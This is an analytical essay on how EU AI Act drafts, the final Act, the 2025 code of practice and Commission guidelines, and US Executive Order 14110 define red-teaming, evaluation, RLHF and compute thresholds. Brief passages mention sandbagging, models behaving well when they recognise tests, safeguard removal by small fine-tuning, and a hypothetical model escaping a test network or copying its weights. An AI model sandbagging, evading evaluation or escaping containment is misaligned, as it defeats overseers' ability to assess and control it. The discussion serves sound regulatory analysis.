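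The analogy did not distort the note's description of red-teaming. According to the note, external testers would "uncover vulnerabilities and identify areas for risk mitigation", which is accurate and keeps finding faults separate from fixing them. The note was also only a request for the ambassadors' early feedback on possible compromises, which it described "without concrete drafting proposals". The analogy never entered operative text, so it does not matter on the first of the three tests.

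### How the vetted testers disappeared

The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on foundation models, as the Council of the EU recorded a month later. A deal on stricter rules for the most powerful models still looked close, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Presidency presented a draft on 5 November and added a proposal on supervision two days later.

By then outside testers no longer had a guaranteed role. Akin describes adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams", so a company could have used only its own staff. According to Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*, the Commission could also delegate its audits of foundation models to independent auditors or to vetted red-team experts. In October the Presidency had kept these roles separate, with red-testers finding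 faults and auditors checking compliance. The two roles need different skills. An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard. A red team's success in breaking into a model doesn't show that the company breached a duty, because no draft required an unbreakable model.

France, Germany and Italy then agreed a joint paper, reported on 18 November, that opposed "untested norms" for foundation models, rejected a two-tier system and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces the text. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* quotes Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, as saying on 15 November that leaving the subject to later implementing acts might unblock the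 talks but was "not the desired scenario". The talks were still blocked in late November, which Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* attributes to the three governments' opposition.

On 28 November the Presidency circulated a text that it described as containing "only very limited obligations". The text dropped the vetted red-testers and any duty to carry out adversarial testing, even for the most capable models. Providers of those models would have had to help draw up codes of practice, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders.

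Other people took over some of the testers' work. The Council of the EU text created a scientific panel of experts, independent of any provider, who could send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The Commission could then evaluate the model and appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so. The Act kept both powers, but it lets the Commission evaluate a model only when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. By contrast, the Presidency had wanted in October for an outsider to attack every very capable model before the public could use it.

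The deletion clearly passes the first two tests. It removed a planned duty, and a company that tested its best model only with its own staff would have breached the October plan but can comply with the Act. The third test is whether a technical mistake caused the change, and there is little evidence of that in the papers. The closest evidence is a complaint by European AI companies that the red-testing process was "not sufficiently clear", but the same companies wanted to keep vetted testers for models whose developers disclose little. Opposition from the EU's three largest economies is a much better explanation, though it is still an inference from the dates, since the Presidency gave no reason for dropping the scheme.

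A trace of the plan remains in Recital 114 of the Act, under which providers should carry out adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". But recitals are not binding, and "as appropriate" lets a provider argue that its own team was enough. The question of when outside testers are needed was left to the code of practice.

### What happened to the RLHF example

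The annex to the 28 November text listed what every provider of a general-purpose model had to document for the authorities. Under item 4, providers had to describe in detail their measures for conducting adversarial testing "(e.g., red teaming)" and their "model adaptations, including alignment and finetuning". The example given for these adaptations was "reinforcement learning with human feedback" (RLHF), which appears nowhere else in the draft.

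The example was technically correct, because RLHF adapts a model, developers use it for alignment, and it is a form of fine-tuning in the broad sense. The pairing with red-teaming looks worse, because testing a model and changing it are different activities, but this conflation is cosmetic. The Presidency did not state that the two were the same, and it asked for an account of both, whereas the word "or" would have let providers choose. If the drafters had split item 4 in two, it is hard to imagine a provider who would satisfy the joint version and breach the separate ones, except perhaps one who read the clumsy grammar literally and described the staff and software used for alignment but not the training itself.

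The final Annex XI keeps the item almost word for word but omits the RLHF example, which was removed between 28 November 2023 and the Act's adoption. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* explains that negotiators agreed on principles in the December deal and left the wording to technical staff. That work went on for weeks, and Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024) contains a "final draft" that officials had updated on 21 January.

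Deleting the example did not change what providers had to do. "E.g." introduces an illustration, so the November text would also have required providers to describe their use of direct preference optimisation or constitutional AI, since both are forms of alignment or fine-tuning. The deletion did remove an example that would have looked dated within a couple of years. The drafts do not explain the change. The drafters may have wanted to avoid a dated example, or a lawyer may have been shortening the text.

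A far more important change was in who had to comply. The annex in the 6 December version already had the heading "Section 1: Information to be provided by all providers", which makes sense only if another section was meant for only some providers. The drafters had therefore begun to divide the annex within eight days of the November text. The Act has that second section, and item 4 is now in it.

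| Information about the model | Who had to record it, 28 November 2023 | Who must record it under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training methods, design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for | All providers | All providers |
| Training data and computation | All providers | All providers |
| Evaluation strategies, with criteria, metrics and results | All providers | Only for models with systemic risk |
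| Measures for adversarial testing, where applicable | All providers | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable | All providers, with RLHF as the example | Only for models with systemic risk, with no example |

The second section adds to the first, so a provider of a model with systemic risk must record everything in the table. Providers give the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request and needn't publish it. Most open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

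A company that trained a mid-sized commercial model with RLHF and had a red team test it for a week would have had to describe both under the November draft. Under the Act it probably still has to mention RLHF, because RLHF is a training technique and determines what the model is optimised for. Whether it has to describe the red-teaming is less certain. Article 53 requires every provider to document the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", which should cover the fact that the company tested and what it found, but the detailed account of methods and metrics is no longer compulsory. The narrowing therefore passes the first two tests, but it does not look like a mistake. A negotiator who wanted to spare smaller European companies the paperwork would have reason to move both red-teaming and alignment training into a section for the largest models, whereas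 someone who had confused the two would have no particular reason to do so.

The Act also uses "alignment" in two senses. In Annex XI, it is something a developer does to a model. In Recital 110, on systemic risks, it is a property the model may lack, as in the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers also use the word both ways, and the context usually makes the meaning clear. The Act gives a provider no basis for arguing that performing alignment in the annex's sense deals with the risk in the recital. Annex XI only asks for a description, and under Article 55 no particular training method is enough to meet the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

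### Model evaluation and adversarial testing

The duty to evaluate changed in the same way as the annex. In October the Presidency wanted every provider of a foundation model to carry out evaluations "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools (i.e. benchmarks)". The bracket was mistaken, because a benchmark, with its fixed questions and scoring rule, is only one kind of evaluation. A study of whether a model helps untrained people to plan an attack is also an evaluation, and no set of exam questions can replace it. If the bracket had become law, a provider could have met the duty by running only a few public benchmarks.

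By 28 November the bracketed text had gone, and providers had to use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This wording is more demanding and will not go out of date. Its breadth is deliberate and defensible, because the same draft left the details to codes of practice. The correction came before anyone had a legal duty, so the mistake had no effect. The later notes do not show whether somebody noticed the error or preferred a more flexible phrase.

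The Council of the EU text of 28 November still put the duty on all providers of general-purpose models, in Article C(1)(a). Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* had the same sentence in Article D(1)(a), which applied only to providers of models with systemic risk. The sentence still applies only to those providers and now opens Article 55(1)(a).

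In the same week, the drafters lowered the threshold for systemic risk. In November they presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and in December they reduced this to 10^25. They also dropped a separate route into the class for models with at least 10,000 business users. For example, a hypothetical model with few business customers, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, needed an evaluation under the November terms but not under the December ones. A similar model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations needed only an evaluation in November, but in December it also came under all the systemic-risk duties. As a result, fewer companies had to evaluate their models, but more of the leading ones had to meet the other systemic-risk duties. This looks like a bargain between Parliament, which wanted binding rules, and governments that wanted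 to protect smaller developers, not a misunderstanding of what evaluations are for.

To Hacker's knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25 operations in December 2023. GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard fell below that threshold. He wanted compulsory red-teaming for every foundation model and a lower threshold of 10^24. He cited an estimate that compliance would cost developers of models at that level about 1 per cent of total development costs.

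The 6 December draft restored adversarial testing as a separate duty, in Article D(1)(d). Providers of models with systemic risk had to carry out and document the testing, either separately or as part of meeting their duty under Article C(1)(a). The cross-reference was wrong because Article C(1)(a) had contained the evaluation duty on 28 November, but the drafters had since moved evaluation to Article D. Article C(1)(a) now required technical documentation, so, read literally, the draft allowed providers to do adversarial testing as part of keeping that documentation up to date. A similar error arose in the same draft when the drafters deleted the criterion about business users, which left point (b) covering models equivalent to "those of points a) and b)", and so referring to itself.

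These mistakes came from tired people renumbering a text, not from confusion about red-teaming. They didn't change the substance either, since the draft required adversarial testing regardless of which article contained the requirement.

The Act combines model evaluation and adversarial testing into one duty. Article 55(1)(a) requires model evaluation, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This change probably came after the political deal, because Hacker still listed the two as separate obligations on 10 December. However, he was summarising and may not have had the latest text. Providers have to do both under either wording.

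The merged wording makes adversarial testing part of evaluation, and evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools", so it seems that red-teaming must be standardised as well. This is odd because most of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed saw red-teaming as open-ended exploration. A sensible reading is that the standard governs how the team plans, records and reports its work but leaves it free to devise its own attacks, though a stricter reader might conclude that only scripted attacks count. Under either reading, the difficulty is a practical one, and Article 55 lets providers rely on codes of practice until a formal standard exists.

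Article 55 requires providers to test "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Testing can't mitigate risks by itself, but "with a view to" only states its purpose, and point (b) of the same article separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The wording therefore doesn't repeat the confusion in the invented clause that let a company choose between RLHF and red-teaming. A company that received forty working attacks and released its model unchanged could not use the test as a defence, at least if the attacks exposed a systemic risk. Article 55 also doesn't require testing to "ensure" that nobody can misuse the model, which is how staff in California later described testing to their legislators. It requires providers to ensure only an adequate level of cybersecurity.

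### What outside papers can and cannot explain

Companies and campaigners sent the negotiators papers throughout that autumn, and some of their phrases resemble the law. The closest match for RLHF is in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that a group of AI associations and three companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, issued on the day of the fourth trilogue. It proposed that every provider should document its fine-tuning data and the people who took part in "adapting the model" by methods such as "reinforcement learning with human feedback". Five weeks later, the Presidency's annex referred to "model adaptations" and to reinforcement learning "with", rather than "from", human feedback.

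That is only suggestive. "With human feedback" was a common variant in 2023, and anybody writing about post-training that year would have thought of RLHF first. The two texts also asked for different things, since the Forum wanted information about the people who did the work and the Presidency wanted a description of the measures. Elsewhere, the Forum clearly borrowed from the Presidency. Its passage on evaluations repeats the Presidency's October phrase about standardised protocols and tools, including the mistaken "(i.e. benchmarks)", so that error passed from the officials to the lobbyists. Its passage on vetted red-testers also copies the Presidency's nearly word for word.

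Longer matches are better evidence of copying. The definition of a floating-point operation in the 28 November text runs to more than thirty words and is identical to the one in the US executive order of 30 October 2023. Two drafters are unlikely to have written it independently. The phrase about alignment in Recital 110 also repeats wording from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and is attributed there to "international approaches". The matching phrase about RLHF is only a few words long and has no such attribution.

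France, Germany and Italy also mentioned red-teaming in their joint paper. They wanted each developer to publish a model card, a short document about a model's abilities and limits, and listed "red-teaming for security assessment" among its usual contents. They did not define red-teaming, and tying it to security could exclude tests for bias or dangerous advice. Ten days after reports of the paper, the Presidency's text of 28 November included a footnote proposing a recital on model cards. The three governments' influence may explain the footnote, though it better explains the general retreat from binding rules. Neither change depended on a technical claim about red-teaming.

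The best-informed of these papers, *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), had the least visible effect on the terms. Bas wrote it for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which studies global catastrophic risks. The paper called for both capability and propensity evaluations of the most advanced models, with a focus on extreme harm, and used "alignment" for what propensity evaluations measure. It treated red-teaming as a complement to both and mentioned RLHF separately, as a way of adjusting a model after an assessment finds a risk. It also called for third parties to run the tests, and for evaluators to consider what a model might do after someone fine-tuned it or connected it to other software.

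Article 55 requires "model evaluation" without drawing any of these distinctions. Under the wording Bas wanted, a provider could not comply by measuring only what its model can do. Under the Act, it could argue that this satisfies point (a), but its position on point (b) would be weak, because a provider that never measured its model's tendencies would struggle to show that it had assessed the loss-of-control risks in Recital 110. The omission therefore makes the duty somewhat harder for the authorities to enforce. The drafters chose to leave the content of the duty to a code and later standards, and there is no sign that they believed evaluating capabilities and evaluating tendencies to be the same.

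The model clause in Bas's paper requires "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity". Parliament had adopted the same list, in the same order, in June, four months before he wrote. A reader who compared his paper only with a later text containing those words might credit him with a list he had taken from the legislators. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets the institutions' positions side by side, which makes such comparisons easier but does not show who persuaded whom.

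### The mistake about FLOPS

The threshold for systemic risk is based on the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications of decimal numbers) a developer uses to train a model. The abbreviation is easy to misread because FLOPs, with a small "s", is usually a plural that counts operations, while FLOPS, with a capital "S", usually means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations.

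The Presidency's October threshold referred to the amount of computation used for training, but the European AI Forum wrongly described it as one of "floating point operations per second". Developers train large models mainly on GPUs and similar specialised chips, yet the Forum said the number was generally related to the use of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and not GPUs. The Forum also saw no correlation between the figure and a model's capabilities, whereas Bas cited research that found a strong one.

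If the first mistake had entered the law, it would have passed the second test more clearly than any other change in these drafts. A threshold of 10^25 operations a second would have been millions of times higher than the speed of the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer of 2023, which performed a little over 10^18. No model would have met the threshold, so the systemic-risk duties would have applied only to models that the Commission designated individually.

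The mistake did not appear in the drafts. On 28 November the Presidency measured the "amount of compute used for its training" in floating-point operations and defined the term. On 6 December the drafters put "cumulative" before "amount", which rules out reading it as a speed. They need not have been responding to the Forum, since their October note had already used the measure correctly.

The Forum's sounder objection was that a fixed number would need constant updating. Others who understood the unit agreed. Kutterer expected the threshold to become less useful as smaller models improved, and the legislators gave the Commission power to amend it. Yet in January 2024, a month after the deal, Kutterer explained FLOPs in a footnote as "Floating-Point Operations Per Second", although the footnoted sentence correctly gave the threshold as a cumulative total.

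## Did the EU's code of practice and guidance repair the wording?

The 2024 AI Act doesn't specify whether evaluators must measure a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, how hard they must try, or when a provider needs outside testers. It puts duties on the "provider" of a model but leaves unclear when a company that retrains somebody else's model becomes a provider.

Two documents from July 2025 address these questions. Independent experts drafted the first, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers, campaigners and officials. Its longest part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with systemic risk. The second document, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, sets out whom the Commission thinks the Act covers.

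### What following the code does for a provider

Signing the code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show compliance by other suitable methods. Signing still has advantages. If the code has been officially assessed as adequate, the Commission will mainly check whether a signatory keeps its commitments, and it may count those commitments in the company's favour when it sets a fine.

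A company that does not sign the code must explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. The code still serves as a benchmark for these companies, because the European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the code's. The Commission also warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

A provider that follows the code isn't legally presumed to have complied with the Act. Only harmonised standards would create that presumption. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the code is a stopgap until they exist. The guidelines don't bind providers either, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that disagrees must be ready to defend its interpretation in court.

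The European Commission also restricted what the drafters could do. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers written between the third draft and the final code, ruled out using the code to define the Act's key concepts or to change the threshold for systemic risk. The third draft proposed a mechanism for reviewing and updating the code, but the final chapter has none. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to provide one, with reviews perhaps every two years.

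### What counts as evaluating a model

| Gap in the Act | Wording in the safety chapter | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers might measure only what a model can do | Evaluations assess "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" | Tendencies become an explicit subject of evaluation |
| No required level of effort | Elicitation allows "accurate measurement of the full range" of these | Evaluators must try as hard as a likely attacker would |
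| "Standardised protocols" might exclude free exploration | Evaluations include "open-ended testing" | Some of the work must look for surprises |
| Outside testing only "as appropriate" | Outsiders have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider | Outside evaluation becomes the normal rule |

Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as running code or searching the web.

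The list of subjects ends in "and/or", so a provider could argue that measuring capabilities is enough. That argument would be weak for the risk of losing control of a model, because the chapter lists misalignment, which is a propensity, as one of the causes. It would be stronger for decisions about releasing a model, because signatories must set risk tiers by capability and only "may" add propensities. The preference for capabilities is understandable, since models can behave well when they recognise a test.

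The rules on elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, are the most useful technical addition. Evaluators must guard against mistaking a refusal for an inability, and against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They may retrain the model, give it more tools or improve their prompts, and should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations, and having staff try offensive prompts for an afternoon would fall well short of the requirements.

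The definition of elicitation is still slightly too broad, because it covers propensities as well as capabilities. Training a model to stop refusing reveals its capabilities but also changes its propensities, so an evaluator would be wrong to report the retrained model's behaviour as the released model's tendency. This mistake should do little harm, since signatories must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited.

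The chapter uses "red-teaming" in two senses without defining it. Under model evaluation, red-teaming is an example of adversarial testing, listed alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. In the appendix on computer security, it means attacking the company's own network and premises, which doesn't show whether the model helps to make weapons. The context makes it clear enough which sense is meant, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the model in any case. Signatories must also test their safeguards against jailbreaks and retraining to the extent that their case for release depends on those safeguards.

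Open-ended testing eases the worry that only scripted attacks would count under Article 55, but some tension remains with the requirement that evaluations be reproducible, meaning that the same inputs and conditions give consistent results. Another team can rerun a prompt that worked but can't repeat the intuition that led someone to try it. The sensible solution is for testers to explore freely and record what they did in enough detail for others to check the findings.

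The drafters also avoided setting a maximum attack success rate. Instead, a signatory must tell the AI Office how it scored each relevant evaluation and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to establish an error rate, but the Office can ask for more.

The European Commission chapter treats testing and repair as separate steps. If a signatory received forty working attacks that made the risk unacceptable, it could not release the model unchanged on the grounds that it had been tested. It would have to add safeguards and assess the model again. The chapter's examples of safeguards include fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, which it accurately describes as changing the model's behaviour. The main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them.

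Providers of smaller models get less help from the code. It was already unclear how much they must record about red-teaming, and the Future of Life Institute's list of categories in the code's documentation form includes training methods, data and energy use, but not evaluation.

### Outside evaluators, with exceptions

Before release, signatories must have independent evaluators test each identified systemic risk as part of the full assessment. After release, they must give a suitable number of outsiders free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

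This restores much of what the Council's Presidency dropped in November 2023, but without the register of testers vetted by the AI Office. The provider finds the evaluators itself and explains its choice to the Office. The definition of independence should exclude a firm that depends on one developer's contracts for its income. A provider that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without outside evaluators, but must take the extra uncertainty into account. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that evaluation firms are still developing and may use inconsistent methods at first.

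A broader exception covers models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared can be the reference even if it never went through the chapter's assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model qualifies if it scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, raises no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

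This is where the chapter comes closest to concluding more than the evidence supports. An earlier release date is no evidence of safety, and a low score on an ability test is weak evidence about a model's propensities. The condition about known differences covers propensities, but a provider can only know about differences it has looked for.

### Specifications, system prompts and behaviour

The chapter requires a signatory to send the AI Office a specification of how it intends the model to operate, "often known as a 'model specification'". The specification has to state the model's principles, how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are documents of this type, though the chapter doesn't use the word "constitution" for a model's principles. A signatory doesn't have to use the document in training,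 so a company that relied on filters and human comparisons could write one solely for the Office.

Signatories must also provide the system prompt as part of the specification. A system prompt is technically different from the principles it is grouped with, but the grouping has no practical effect because the glossary defines a system prompt correctly and signatories must supply both. If the chapter had let companies choose between them, they could have submitted a one-page prompt instead of the principles.

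The European Commission text separates the specification, which covers what the company intends, from other parts of the same report, which cover the model's actual propensities and the evaluation results. Evaluators should receive the specification where relevant, so they can look for departures from it. However, the chapter does not expressly require signatories to list those departures. A company could submit its principles and test results and leave the AI Office to compare them.

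### When retraining makes a company a provider

In its questions and answers, the European Commission called this a difficult question with potentially large economic consequences. The guidelines give different answers for the original developer and for everyone else. For the original developer, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and later changes, including RLHF, do not make it a new model. The developer must still keep the model's documentation and risk assessment up to date.

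Another company becomes the provider of a modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with an earlier working paper and notes that the final text explicitly restricts this threshold to downstream companies.

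Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) on 7 trillion tokens. The guidelines offer an approximation for such models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This gives about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is 9.8 × 10^23. A second company then adds alignment training by direct preference optimisation, using a million pairs of answers with 1,000 tokens in each answer. That is 2 billion tokens, or about 8.4 × 10^20 operations, which is roughly 0.03 per cent of the original computation and less than a thousandth of the threshold. It would still be far below the threshold if this estimate were ten times too low. Since both calculations use the same number of parameters, the second company would have to train on a third as many tokens as the first, here about 2.3 trillion, to reach the threshold.

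If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model this is 3.3 × 10^22 operations, still forty times what the company used. The fallback matters more for very large models. For example, a modification that used 4 × 10^24 operations is well below a third of an original that needed 5 × 10^25. But if the original's developer keeps that figure secret and the company modifying the model can't estimate it, the company must compare itself with 3.3 × 10^24 and so becomes a provider with all the systemic-risk duties.

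The guidelines correctly separate training from testing. Companies don't count computation used for "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, or for training a reward model. But they must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data when checking whether a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold. The computation a model uses to rewrite its own answers under constitutional AI would count, whereas human raters' judgements add nothing to the total because they use no computation. The amounts involved are usually too small to affect whether a model reaches the threshold.

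Computation is a poor measure of changes in safety, which makes the rule weak. Training on 100 examples can be enough to restore a model's harmful capabilities. At 1,000 tokens per example, this would take about 4.2 × 10^16 operations on the model above, less than one 20-millionth of the threshold. Removing the safeguards might well cause a significant change in systemic risk, which is the Commission's actual test, but it would fall far short of the indicative criterion.

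The Commission's public FAQ makes this worse by dropping the word "indicative". According to the FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. This presents a rough measure as a definitive test, and a company that read only the FAQ would conclude that it could remove a model's safeguards without becoming a provider by using less computation than that.

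The rule can still be defended. Thousands of companies fine-tune models, and most do nothing dangerous. The Commission reasons that an original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of a very large modification, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The code requires the provider's safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how it releases the model. This division of responsibility is reasonable when the provider keeps control of the weights, but much less convincing for an open-weight model, because the provider can't stop anyone from retraining a downloaded copy.

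### When a test causes real harm

Article 55 requires providers of models to report serious incidents, but the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems rather than models. The guidelines apply the definition's list of harms to models: death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The European Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

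Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model by asking it to attack a mock server, but a misconfigured network lets the model break into a real company's database. The texts can be read either as requiring the developer to report this or as not requiring it.

The developer could rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 55 expressly mentions development in its duty to assess and mitigate risks, but not in its duty to report incidents. The AI Office could reply that signatories promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which begins at pretraining. The European Commission also considers that some duties explicitly or implicitly apply before release.

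The Office's case is stronger against a signatory, because it has accepted the lifecycle wording. If the breach was serious, the code would require the signatory to file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. A non-signatory could more easily defend the narrower reading, and could also argue that the guidelines cover only breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", a phrase that fits stolen weights better than a break-in at another company. If the model was already on the market when the test took place, the exclusion for pre-market testing would not apply.

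If the model had tried to escape and failed, the event would probably be a "near miss". Signatories must consider near misses in their risk assessments, but have no separate deadline for reporting them. The distinction depends on the resulting harm, so two models with the same dangerous tendency could lead to different reports because only one of their networks was set up properly.

### What changed in 2026

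*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of conformity. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, taking account of the member states' opinion.

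The recital that explains this change wrongly cites Article 54(2) as a basis for relying on codes. Article 54 is about representatives of foreign providers, and the correct reference is Article 55(2). The error doesn't change anyone's duties, because a recital can't amend an article.

Legislators did not amend Article 53, Article 55, Annex XI or the definition of a serious incident. They postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but not the duties for general-purpose models. They also kept the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The chairs of the safety chapter had written the chapter for an expected 5 to 15 providers, and had warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

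The regulation did add technical language to the Act. From 2 December 2026 it bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. If a system could foreseeably and reproducibly do this, its provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. A recital's list of possible safeguards includes refusal training, data cleaning and filters. Refusal training can't guarantee prevention, and the recital is more realistic than the article because it accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. A developer whose excellent safeguards are occasionally defeated by a determined user would satisfy the recital but might have to argue that it complies with the article, though the words "reasonable and adequate" should help its case.

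The European Union text treats testing separately from these safeguards. Another recital describes red-teaming and evaluation as ways to assess whether a system complies, and recognises that testers may need to generate prohibited material, which they can do lawfully where national law gives them a defence.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so breaking a promise in the code matters legally only if the company has also failed in a duty under the Act.

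### Correction, or choices moved into guidance?

The code's safety chapter is the main evidence that the wording was repaired. Its commitments, which the Commission can use as a benchmark, reflect that refusals can hide abilities, that testing a model doesn't fix it, and that a company's intentions don't prove how its model behaves. Legislators had asked for such a code in the Act, and had good reason not to write the evaluation methods of 2023 into a regulation that takes years to amend.

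The opposing argument is that the code and guidance settled consequential questions after the elected legislators had finished. The Act doesn't say when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, so the Commission set a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. It consulted the public for a month and published the threshold about two weeks before the duties took effect. The code's drafters decided when outsiders should test a model, which was one of the most contested points in the 2023 negotiations. Companies may legally ignore both the threshold and the testing rules, but doing so invites closer scrutiny, and the Commission has been able to issue fines since August 2026.

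The Act contained few outright technical errors for the experts to correct, so they mostly made choices that the legislators had postponed. The choices in the code are mostly sound, and a company can openly decline to follow them. The one-third rule is harder to defend as mere technical guidance, because it helps determine whether a company has any duties as a provider. The Commission can change that rule without a vote in Parliament.

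## What does "red-teaming" mean in US law?

President Joe Biden defined AI red-teaming in an executive order signed on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so a new president can cancel it without a vote in Congress. Biden wanted companies to report what their red teams found. Legislators in Colorado and Texas have also put red-teaming into statutes, but they did so to offer companies a defence if testing exposed a violation. Under a broad definition of red-teaming, companies would have more to report under a rule like Biden's, and more kinds of testing could qualify them for the defence in a state law.

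### The definition in Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines AI red-teaming as any "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system. The rest of the definition only describes usual practice. Testers "often" work in a controlled environment and with the developer's help, and "most often" they are dedicated red teams using adversarial methods.

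Older definitions of red-teaming centre on simulating an adversary. A University at Albany glossary (2019) defines it as any activity that simulates an adversary's decisions or behaviour and uses the measured results to improve defences. The glossary treats penetration testing, in which authorised people try to get past a system's security features, as a separate activity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards, has a similar entry for *red team*, taken from a 2022 glossary for national security systems. Its entry for *red team exercise* requires the simulated attack to reflect real-world conditions and give a comprehensive picture of an organisation's security.

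| Question | University at Albany | NIST's security glossary | Executive Order 14110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests? | People acting as the adversary | An authorised group organised to imitate an attacker | Usually a dedicated red team, but anyone may |
| By what method? | Simulating an adversary and measuring the results | Simulating an attack under real-world conditions | Any structured testing, usually adversarial |
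| For which flaws? | Weaknesses in defences | Weaknesses in an organisation's security | Any, including discriminatory outputs, unexpected behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse |
| With whose help? | Not specified | The team shows the defenders what works | Often the developer's |

Suppose a developer gives a model 2,000 biology questions to test whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. Most AI researchers would call this an evaluation, and a security specialist would not call it red-teaming because nobody plays an attacker. It still fits the order's definition of red-teaming because it is a structured search for flaws.

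The definition also sets no minimum for time, skill or independence. The word "structured" probably excludes an employee who types rude questions at random, but not one who works through a written list of them in an afternoon. Nor does the definition require the developer's help. That help can make testing much more productive, for instance by giving testers a version of the model without filters, but testers who rely on a company for access are less independent of it.

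### Was the definition too broad?

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra criticised the definition in a commentary for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They called it an umbrella term for many kinds of test and warned agencies against conflating them. They argued that traditional red-teaming can't replace penetration testing, automated scanning or bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report faults. These methods all differ, but any of them could count as AI red-teaming under the order. Geiger and Chopra also worried that enthusiasm for red-teaming would distract from other safeguards, such as incident response plans.

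But Geiger and Chopra also welcomed testing for harms unrelated to security. A hiring tool can mark down disabled applicants without anyone attacking it, so a definition of red-teaming that required an adversary might exclude a test for this bias. The White House had already endorsed a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention that used "red team" in the wider sense. Participants tried to make language models produce discriminatory output, harmful advice and wrong calculations.

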